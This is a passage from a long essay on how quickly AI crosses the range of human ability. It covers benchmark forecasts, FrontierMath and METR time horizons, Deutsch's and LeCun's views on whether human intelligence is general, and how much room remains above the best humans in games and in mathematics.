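The medallist's MATH score also fits badly with such a high tier. By 2025 leading models were scoring above 90% on MATH, so that result alone would put the medallist below them. Yet the top tier is at 4.53, far above GPT-5 at 2.81. It is probably that high mainly because one person was skilled at recognising places. In the lab's later version with four scales, the same medallist counts as a domain expert.

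The dates apply only to technical and scientific tests. The lab left out eight of the original 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranked above the experts, who had mostly taken harder tests. One reader objected that the people in all these tiers are still employable. The lab replied that the dates are about accuracy on closed-ended questions and don't show that a model can do an expert's job.

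### Checking the projection against later models

The lab made its projection when GPT-5 was the strongest model in its data. Checking the projection against newer models requires converting the lab's units into points on the current Epoch index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on that index and GPT-5 scores 150. On the lab's scale, GPT-5 is at 2.81, and the lab's line puts leading models at about 1.8 in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. One of the lab's units is therefore worth roughly 20 index points.

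Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 166 on the index. That converts to about 3.6, which matches the line's value for the leading models in that month. At the same pace, the remaining 0.9 units would take about 13 months, so the October 2027 date still looked right.

More recent evidence suggests an earlier date. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic sped up 1.9-fold, measured on the company's own index. If the leading models kept that pace, the last stretch would take about seven months and end in spring 2027. But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible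 interpretations.

The placement of top performers on the scale is a bigger source of error in the date than the pace of AI progress. The lab's range of May 2027 to March 2028 doesn't account for uncertainty about that placement. Moving top performers up or down by half a unit would shift the date by about seven months.

### Fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4

Progress on the hardest mathematics tests has been even faster. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its top level, Tier 4, each spending weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI thought AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem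 that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The revision can't account for much of the rise, because in July 2025 all the models together had solved only three problems. Even if all three were among the 31 unchanged problems, their combined score on those 31 would have been only about 10%.

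These 14 months don't cover the whole human range, because even the lower level is far above the median adult, who would score zero. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In a 2025 competition, teams totalling about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours, with internet access. No group of people has a published score on Tier 4. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore shows how quickly AI went from solving almost none of these specialist problems to solving nearly all of them, but not when it passed any particular human group.

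The choice of upper level matters just as much. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A model can answer nearly every question that specialists have already answered and still make little progress on the ones they haven't. This changed quickly when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that October.

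### Time horizons and the length of the task

METR introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks at a 50% success rate. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

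When AI catches up with a professional depends on the length of the job. If catching up means succeeding 50% of the time, models caught up on one-hour jobs in early 2025 and on 27-hour jobs in late 2026. If the length of job they can do kept doubling at the same rate, they would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a year of it (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. The dates for one-hour and year-long jobs are more than three years apart, even though the professional is the same.

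The professionals METR timed are well above the median adult. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years' experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, so an AI with a 50% success rate doesn't necessarily match these professionals, who might fail some tasks more than half the time and others hardly ever. They also start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

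Measurements of long tasks are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original prediction, but it used different tasks, so the result doesn't show whether that prediction was right.

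The length of task an AI can complete, called its horizon, also depends on the success rate required. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's, and his numbers put the horizon inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes. Yet OpenAI also estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so its horizon is a matter of hours if the required success rate is only 50%. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower even a perfect model's success rate.

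AI is also further behind on work that a computer can't grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How effort changes the crossing time

A crossing can be quick because the human range is narrow or because developers are moving fast. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. The same move from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks would take about 3.4 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one. The post links the faster rate to spending on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or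 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

Developers' priorities also affect the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

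Chess shows how much the time it takes to cross the human range can depend on method and computing power. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying a leading chess program in about four hours of training, using thousands of specialised chips. Researchers had taken 49 years to cross the same range. Most of those years went into finding better methods and waiting for faster computers, both of which were available to AlphaZero's developers.

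AI can take longer to cross the human range when its abilities are uneven. A program may need only a few strengths to beat beginners, but a champion will look for its weaknesses. Chess programs were better than masters at spotting short tactical combinations long before they could beat them reliably, because the programs were worse at long-term planning. For the same reason, a general-purpose model may outperform the average person because of its knowledge, then take years to overcome the weaknesses that keep it from performing as well as a good employee.

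How fast an AI is allowed to act can change how it compares with humans, even when the skill being tested stays the same. After AlphaStar's win, many observers complained that it had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks this is mostly correct. With a stricter speed limit, AlphaStar might have reached professional level later.

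### Overnight or over decades

By the lab's dates, general-purpose models passed the average person on technical tests in December 2022 and were still below the top performers in September 2026, so Scott Alexander's illustration of an overnight crossing is wrong for them. During those years, many people used systems that were helpful but that experts could often correct. After GPT-4's release, Yudkowsky said in an interview that AI was staying near human level for longer than he had imagined.

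AlphaZero crossed the human range in less than a day, so AI can cross it very quickly where a program can learn from self-play. Feedback is slower and less reliable in research and most jobs.

The proportions in Yudkowsky's diagram fit the historical record better than the overnight prediction does. AI research began as a field in 1956, so AI took about 66 years to reach the average person on these tests, and the lab expects it to cross the rest of the human range in about five. But counting from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, AI took only four and a half years to reach the average person, about as long as the lab expects the rest to take. The diagram therefore fits the record only if the decades before language models count as part of the same effort.

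Several decades, the time the crossing took in board games, also seems too long for technical tests. General-purpose models went from the level of an average person to that of a domain expert on these tests in about two and a half years. In 2015, Grace claimed only that general AI would take some time to cross the human range, which has proved right. The crossing could take much longer where AI still performs poorly, as in household work, and results in mathematics and programming are little help in estimating how long.

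The AI Futures Project's simulations imply that AI would take five months to go from the research taste of the median researcher to that of the best. This would be shorter than any of the field-wide crossings measured here, but it covers only the upper part of the human range and assumes that AI will speed up its own development. Faster chess programs didn't help their programmers write better ones, so past crossing times can't show how large this speedup will be.

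## Whether human intelligence is already fully general

Crossing times measure how fast machines move through the human range, but they can't show whether different kinds of mind are possible beyond it. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no such minds are possible. *Book Review*, a summary of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes his conclusion that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks humans are specialists who only seem general to themselves. If he is right, machines may be able to do a great deal that people cannot.

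### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, was answering the worry that humans might one day be to AGIs as insects are to humans. By AGI he means a program that creates explanations as people do, which is a different standard from median human performance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
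2. Thinking is a form of computation, and the human brain is a universal computer.
3. People can create explanations without limit, so they can explain anything that has an explanation.
4. Technology can increase human speed and memory until both match a machine's.
5. Therefore no mind can understand what people in principle cannot, and a machine could exceed us only in speed and memory.

Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* divides the argument into a hardware part, which covers the first, second and fourth steps, and a software part, which is the third step. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

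### What makes a computer universal

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. One table might make it add numbers, and another sort words. Turing showed that some tables make a machine universal, meaning it can do whatever any other such machine would do. If someone writes the other machine's table on its tape, the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out.

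Phones and supercomputers are both universal computers, apart from their finite memory. With enough storage, a phone could run a supercomputer's weather forecast, but it would finish too late to predict the weather.

Turing also proved that even a universal computer can't work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. This limit applies to all computers, so a superintelligent machine would have no advantage over us here.

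Deutsch thinks universality tends to arrive in a jump. In his example, the ancient Greek number system had a largest number it could express, while the ten digits we use now can express any number. He believes human thought made a similar jump, from a limited repertoire to an unlimited one.

There is good evidence that people are universal in Turing's sense. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that some universal machines use fewer than two dozen rules, and that people can learn such systems and reason about how they behave. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) also holds that people can follow any instructions they can memorise, on any data they can memorise, but notes that they usually run out of memory quickly. Writing things down solves that problem, so the second premise is true of a person who has pencil, paper and enough patience.

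### One answer from a language model, by hand

A language model produces its answers by arithmetic, so a person could in principle do the same work on paper. Estimating how long this would take requires some assumptions:

- The model has 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and uses all of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so this is a round guess.
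- Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token.
- The answer is 500 tokens long, or about 375 words.
- The person takes ten seconds per operation, makes no mistakes and works 2,000 hours a year.

The total is then:

100 billion × 2 × 500 = 10^14 operations

10^14 operations × 10 seconds = 10^15 seconds, or about 140 million working years

A single token would take about 280,000 years, or more than 5,000 careers of 50 years each. With 2,000 numbers on each sheet, the parameters alone would fill a stack of paper five kilometres high. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and 50,000 tokens of it would take 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

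The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing the conclusion. "In principle" allows for any finite amount of time and memory, including amounts that no person will ever have.

If eight billion people divided the work, and nobody ever had to wait for anyone else's result, the 500-token answer would take each person about 35 hours. Deutsch's simpler remedy is to use a computer. He quotes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it, and sees computers as a better pencil.

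### What the person with the pencil would understand

Suppose the model's answer is in Mandarin and the person doing the arithmetic knows no Mandarin. After 140 million years, they will have written a fluent reply without knowing what it says. The philosopher John Searle used a similar thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Someone who rejects his conclusion can hold that the person, the paper and the rules together understand Mandarin, but the person alone still doesn't.

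A contributor to the discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives a more ordinary example. In kindergarten, he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computational step. But he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again.

Something that can run any program therefore doesn't necessarily understand everything the program's author understands. Deutsch distinguishes these two abilities, so he needs the third premise, which he supports in two ways.

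The first is that explaining is a general procedure. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. Apes can copy complicated behaviour without knowing what each action is for, but people guess at the purpose, and that method isn't restricted to particular subjects. On this view, nothing is beyond human understanding in the way that trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee's.

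The comparison with computers weakens here because a universal computer runs any program that someone gives it, whereas an explainer has to find the explanation. A trivial program that prints every possible text in order of length would eventually print every explanation, yet nobody would call it a universal explainer. A mind's ability to explain depends on which guesses it tends to make and how well it recognises the good ones. Human brains may be disposed never to make some kinds of guess, and the method of guessing and criticising can't correct for guesses that nobody makes.

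Deutsch's second defence is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if even extra speed and memory could not help us understand those parts, Rees's view amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. But something can have a natural explanation that only some minds can grasp, just as quantum phenomena had one before any animal on Earth could understand it.

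He gave Patel a better reply when he said we could install whatever was missing. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job. This makes the conclusion very hard to deny, because a sufficiently rebuilt human could do whatever any other mind does, but also much less interesting. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind too, after intricate changes to its neurons. If rebuilding is allowed, apes can also understand quantum theory "in principle", so that ability no longer distinguishes humans from apes.

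### Differences between people

Patel also asked whether every person can explain what the cleverest people can. By his figures, 21% to 24% of American adults are at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is software, meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of a friend whose brain is capable of learning Mandarin and who would like to speak it, but who will never want it enough to do the work.

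Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if differences in IQ come from upbringing and choice. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but inherited differences in the brain are the simpler explanation, since nobody has identified such a trait and it would have to affect separate families in much the same way.

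Deutsch treats prehistory similarly. He holds that people with a full capacity for explanation made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures punished new ideas. He may be right about those cultures, but he can now always attribute any failure to explain something, whether by a person or a whole era, to a lack of interest, bad ideas or oppression rather than a lack of capacity.

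### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defended a version of Rees's suggestion. McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it cannot form the concepts the theory needs. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the theory of electrons. He saw no reason to expect humans to be the only species without such limits.

McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. He argued roughly as follows:

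1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain.
3. Perception shows us the brain but not consciousness.
4. When we infer things we can't observe, we model them on things we can, so inference from what we perceive in the brain won't produce the missing concept either.
5. The explanation therefore exists, but we cannot grasp it.

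This involves nothing supernatural, so Deutsch's reply to Rees doesn't work against it. A mind that formed concepts differently might find the explanation easy.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Physicists now work with curved space-time and with quantum states that resemble nothing anyone has seen. They reached these ideas through mathematics, which seems to let people reason far beyond what they can picture. The lack of an agreed theory of consciousness is only weak evidence for closure, since people also took thousands of years to explain the motion of the planets.

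McGinn and Deutsch agree that the world has natural explanations and that other animals can't understand many of them. They disagree about whether humans have crossed a threshold beyond which we can understand any of them. Humans would find this difficult to settle, because we can't list the concepts we are unable to form. At most we can notice that every approach we know has failed to solve a problem.

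If there are truths that humans can't grasp, machines may not be able to grasp them either. A model that learned its concepts from human writing may have inherited our blind spots, a possibility the abstraction barrier also raises.

### When a difference in degree becomes one in kind

Deutsch treats speed and memory as mere differences of degree, but too little memory can make a task impossible rather than slow. For example, a program might check whether the brackets in a text match by counting how many are open. If it can only count to seven, it can handle brackets nested seven deep but not eight, however long it runs.

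*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people would fail to comprehend some explanations from a superintelligence. Computer scientists rank abstract machines in a hierarchy, in which the simpler ones cannot recognise some patterns that the more complex ones can. The paper accepts that people are at the top of this hierarchy in theory, but argues that their small memories put them lower in practice.

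The hierarchy doesn't support such a sharp division. A superintelligent machine would also have a finite memory, so strictly speaking it would be a larger member of the same class as a person. Whether a difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind depends on the problem and the time available. Someone who needs 140 million years to compose a reply can't take part in a conversation, even if they can produce all the same replies as everyone else.

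Whether a person can understand something depends mainly on the length of the shortest explanation they could follow. A specialist can master a difficult textbook in a year. If the shortest explanation of some fact ran to a billion pages, reading it at two minutes a page would take nearly 17,000 working years, and the reader would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. Storing all the pages on a computer would not amount to grasping how they fit together.

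The usual reply is that people get round this with abstractions. No engineer keeps track of every transistor in a chip, but engineers understand chips through layers of simpler descriptions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts two possibilities for AI systems. The systems may depend on "alien concepts", which affect what they do but which people cannot understand. Alternatively, people could understand the systems given enough time, memory aids and good, concise explanations, a view the paper calls strong explanatory optimism. Deutsch's conclusion holds in practice if everything important has a short enough explanation, but nobody has shown that it does.

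So far, AI's achievements mostly look different from human ones only in degree. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which human programmers could have done more slowly. Mathematics is a better test, because a machine might find a proof that works for reasons no person can follow. An AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. This supports Deutsch only modestly, because the model had learned its mathematics from people and people had chosen the question.

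Even if people can understand every explanation, machines can still outperform them. Deutsch's argument is about understanding, and he has never denied that a chess program without any understanding can beat everyone. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. Superintelligence is usually defined by performance, so a machine that met the usual definitions would be consistent with his argument.

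### The view that humans are not general at all

Yann LeCun argues that human intelligence is not general, because there are tasks people do badly. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta avoided the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he later went further on a podcast, calling our sense of being general an illusion. One of his examples was chess. Playing it well by calculation requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to do this.

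Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that humans could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

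LeCun then set out his position more fully with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people call themselves general only because they define generality by what humans can do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player that human adaptation has produced. Since a program that beats him is no longer especially hard to write, they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

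They answer Hassabis by saying that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous. Just for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, there are 2^1024 possible rules, a 309-digit number. But no machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules either, and nearly all of them are arbitrary lists with no use. The count shows that neither people nor machines can be fully general, so it gives no reason to rank people below machines.

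Hassabis and LeCun are largely answering different questions. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun describes how well it performs when both are limited. The pencil-and-paper calculation shows how much the two can differ.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 about methods that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. All such methods, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally, provided they never try the same candidate twice.

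Suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box you open first contains a prize in four of the eight. If you open two boxes, you find at least one prize in six of the eight, whatever order you choose and even if the first result guides your second choice. No strategy is better than another, because the contents of one box tell you nothing about the others.

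Strategy matters once the prizes follow a pattern. Suppose you know that exactly two of the three boxes contain prizes and that those two are next to each other. Opening the middle box first always succeeds, while opening the left one first succeeds only half the time.

The theorem therefore depends on treating all problems as equally likely. Almost all of them are patternless noise, whereas the real world is full of regularities. The Legg–Hutter score avoids the result by giving simpler environments more weight. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post, calls such theorems uninteresting because we only need intelligence that works in most environments. But most of the problems in the original theorem are noise, so we need intelligence that works in environments with the kinds of pattern found in the real world.

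Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no system can be best at everything. But the theorem allows one machine to beat every human at every task people care about, and to lose its advantage only on the vast number of meaningless problems. The theorem applies to human brains as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at human level.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make the practical argument that a system with finite energy has less of it for each task as it takes on more tasks. This is true when tasks have nothing in common, but learning arithmetic helps with both bookkeeping and physics. They themselves want AI to acquire general knowledge of the world that transfers between tasks.

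The 2014 post uses invented numbers to show how specialists could still outperform generalists. It scores systems on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies each system's scores to measure its power. An even system with (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, while one with (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. That assumption about effort looks less plausible now that general-purpose language models lead the field. A generalist can also use specialists, as when a language model runs a chess program.

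### Tasks that human brains are badly built for

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, yet they want researchers to aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do things we can't. The limits of human intelligence are, if anything, a reason to expect superhuman machines rather than an argument against them. Yudkowsky's point that the brain evolved for hunting and not for science supports a similar conclusion.

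*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that much of human intelligence is a way of coping with the fixed computing capacity of a single brain. We should therefore expect AI systems to share the resulting habits of mind only when they face the same constraints.

A commenter on the 2014 post argues that people learn new subjects partly by mapping them onto something the brain already handles well, as when we picture a graph as a landscape. The commenter suggests that a person who could think natively in a few more domains, and translate ideas into them, might seem superintelligent. For instance, we can picture three dimensions but have to calculate in ten, so a mind that could picture ten might simply see results that take us pages of algebra.

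Another commenter takes the opposite view, that humans look remarkably general on real tasks. Evolution never prepared anyone for chemical engineering or programming, the commenter points out, yet people specialise in thousands of such fields. The post's example of human weakness, predicting what a randomly chosen computer program will do, is unfair because nothing with limited computing power can do it reliably.

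### What would count against each view

| View | What it predicts about the gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal explainers (Deutsch) | Machines may be much faster and remember more, but people with time and good tools can follow any explanation a machine finds | A theory that demonstrably works, and that machines can teach one another, but that experts still can't learn after years of well-supported effort |
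| Cognitive closure (McGinn) | On some subjects people make no progress however long they try, while a differently built mind might | A generally accepted human explanation of a supposedly closed subject, such as consciousness |
| Specialised humans (LeCun) | The gap is widest on tasks unlike those the brain evolved for, and specialised machines do best | Machines that stall near human level on such tasks, or generalists that beat specialists built with the same resources |

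Deutsch's view is the hardest of the three to test, because its defenders can always say that people need more time or better tools. Researchers can still test a practical version of it by giving mathematicians a machine's proof and a year to study it, then checking whether they can use its ideas on a new problem without the machine's help. If the mathematicians kept succeeding as the proofs became stranger, that would support Deutsch's view. If they could confirm each step but never use the ideas, they would be in much the same position as the person with the pencil.

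## How much room there is above the best humans

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence think the best people are already close to the best possible performance on many important tasks. If they are right, even an unlimited mind would do little better on those tasks.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a task might leave little room above humans. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, which Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling. They expect plenty of room on many other tasks, so whether the critics are right depends on the task.

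### Games that computers have solved

Machines can't surpass the best humans at noughts and crosses, because two careful players always draw. There is a little room above the best humans in draughts, although perfect play by both sides also ends in a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the draughts program Chinook, announced that result in 2007. His computers had worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions.

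The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to perfect play. He lost fewer than ten games in about four decades of serious play, so even a perfect opponent would probably have drawn with him most of the time. Programs have more room to improve their results against weaker players. Perfect play guarantees only a draw, and a program that sets traps could win more often than one that merely avoids losing moves.

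Nobody has solved chess, but computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. They start from all the checkmates, find every position that leads to one in a single move, then every position that leads to those, and so on. The resulting tables give the best move in each position.

Strong players can fall well short of the perfect play in these tables. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built one for queen against rook, an ending that players thought was a fairly easy win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, bet that he could win it against the computer. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within 50, after which the rules allow a draw. He studied the ending, tried again two weeks later and won on the 50th move. Later tables contain forced wins more than 500 moves long, and grandmasters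 can see no purpose in most of the moves.

### Chess and Go on a full board

The best chess program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect to score about two points in 100 games against it.

This subtraction isn't reliable, however, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Suppose two islands hold chess tournaments only for their own residents, and each gives its average player a rating of 1500. Even if everyone on one island is far stronger, the two averages will still match, because the ratings depend only on results within each island. A few matches between the islands would help. The Swedish association behind the program ratings did something similar around 1990, when it tested programs against local tournament players. But programs have gained well over a thousand points since then,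 almost entirely in games against one another.

AI Impacts points out that the human chess record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero.

Handicap games avoid the problem of separate rating pools. In January 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, and gave him an advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. Four games can't measure the gap precisely, but a human of Nakamura's strength would normally expect to lose to him from such positions.

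The best chess programs may be close to perfect play, because most experts believe that perfect chess, like perfect draughts, ends in a draw. A perfect player that won one game in ten against a top program and drew the rest would score 55%, a rating lead of only 35 points. The program could still make many inaccurate moves, as long as few of them were bad enough to lose the game.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, estimated that perfect chess play would have a rating of about 3600. Players' errors shrink as their ratings rise, and he extended that trend until the errors disappeared. The estimate uses the human scale, so it puts the ceiling about 700 points above Carlsen's record. It can't show how close programs are to perfect play, because their ratings come from another pool. It is also a long extrapolation, and in 2020 AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound.

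Go players measure large skill differences in handicap stones, extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Before computers became strong, professionals commonly guessed they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and beat him in 77 moves. In 2019 Lee Sedol won one of the two games he played with a two-stone handicap against another program, HanDol.

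These few games suggest that perfect play is at least two stones above the best humans. The gap may be much larger, because KataGo's losses to ring attacks show that even very strong programs have serious weaknesses. Researchers have solved Go on a five-by-five board, where the first player can capture everything, but the full board has far too many positions for the same methods to work.

### Ceilings that mathematicians can prove

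Outside games, some of the best-understood limits concern how much work a calculation takes. Sorting a list is a simple example. A list of 1,000 names could start in any of 1000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Comparing two names has two possible results, so in the worst case it eliminates at most half of the remaining orders. A method that relies on such comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(1000!) of them, which rounds up to 8,530.

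Merge sort, a method that John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 names. Even a far greater intelligence couldn't reduce that worst case by more than about 5% using a method that compares names two at a time. Sorting the names into piles by their first letter, then by their second, doesn't use such comparisons and can beat that limit.

The limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied is much more surprising. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the standard way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the power of n from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method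 can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

| Method or result | Power of n | How much the work grows when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best human result, 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| Proved limit, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many experts expected | 2 | 4 times |

Maier (2026) describes the last steps in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI-generated results from OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4 at the start of October 2026. Three mathematicians then showed that this kind of argument could not do better, though a different approach still might. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no approach can.

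That proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than another theorem allows. The October argument proved that faster methods exist but didn't produce one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explicitly constructs methods that come as close to 9/4 as desired.

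People had already lowered the power of n by 0.63 out of a possible 0.75. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, going from the standard method to the limit reduces the work by a factor of 1,000. The best human methods had already reduced it by a factor of about 330, leaving a further factor of about three.

Experts had expected more room for improvement. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical, but hadn't expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. Even specialists can therefore be badly wrong about how much room remains.

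The limit has little effect on the computers people use. An exponent describes how work grows for very large matrices and ignores constant factors. The methods with the lowest exponents have such large constant factors that nobody uses them. Maier expects no change to practical computing. The theorem also counts steps in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't limit the speed of chips or methods that give approximate answers.

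A low ceiling on the result also doesn't imply that machines and people are close in ability. People had worked on matrix multiplication for over fifty years, and only 0.12 of improvement was left in the exponent. AI took about two months to find that improvement and prove that no more was possible, so the gap in mathematical research was large.

### Limits on any mind

A few limits apply to every possible intelligence. Turing proved that no computer can work out, for every program, whether it will stop, and no amount of intelligence can recover information that isn't there. Suppose a spy shifts each letter of a message by its own random number, and the recipient has the same list of numbers. An eavesdropper who intercepts 12 letters can't tell whether they stand for "attack at dawn" or "retreat at six", because each message has a list of numbers that would produce those letters.

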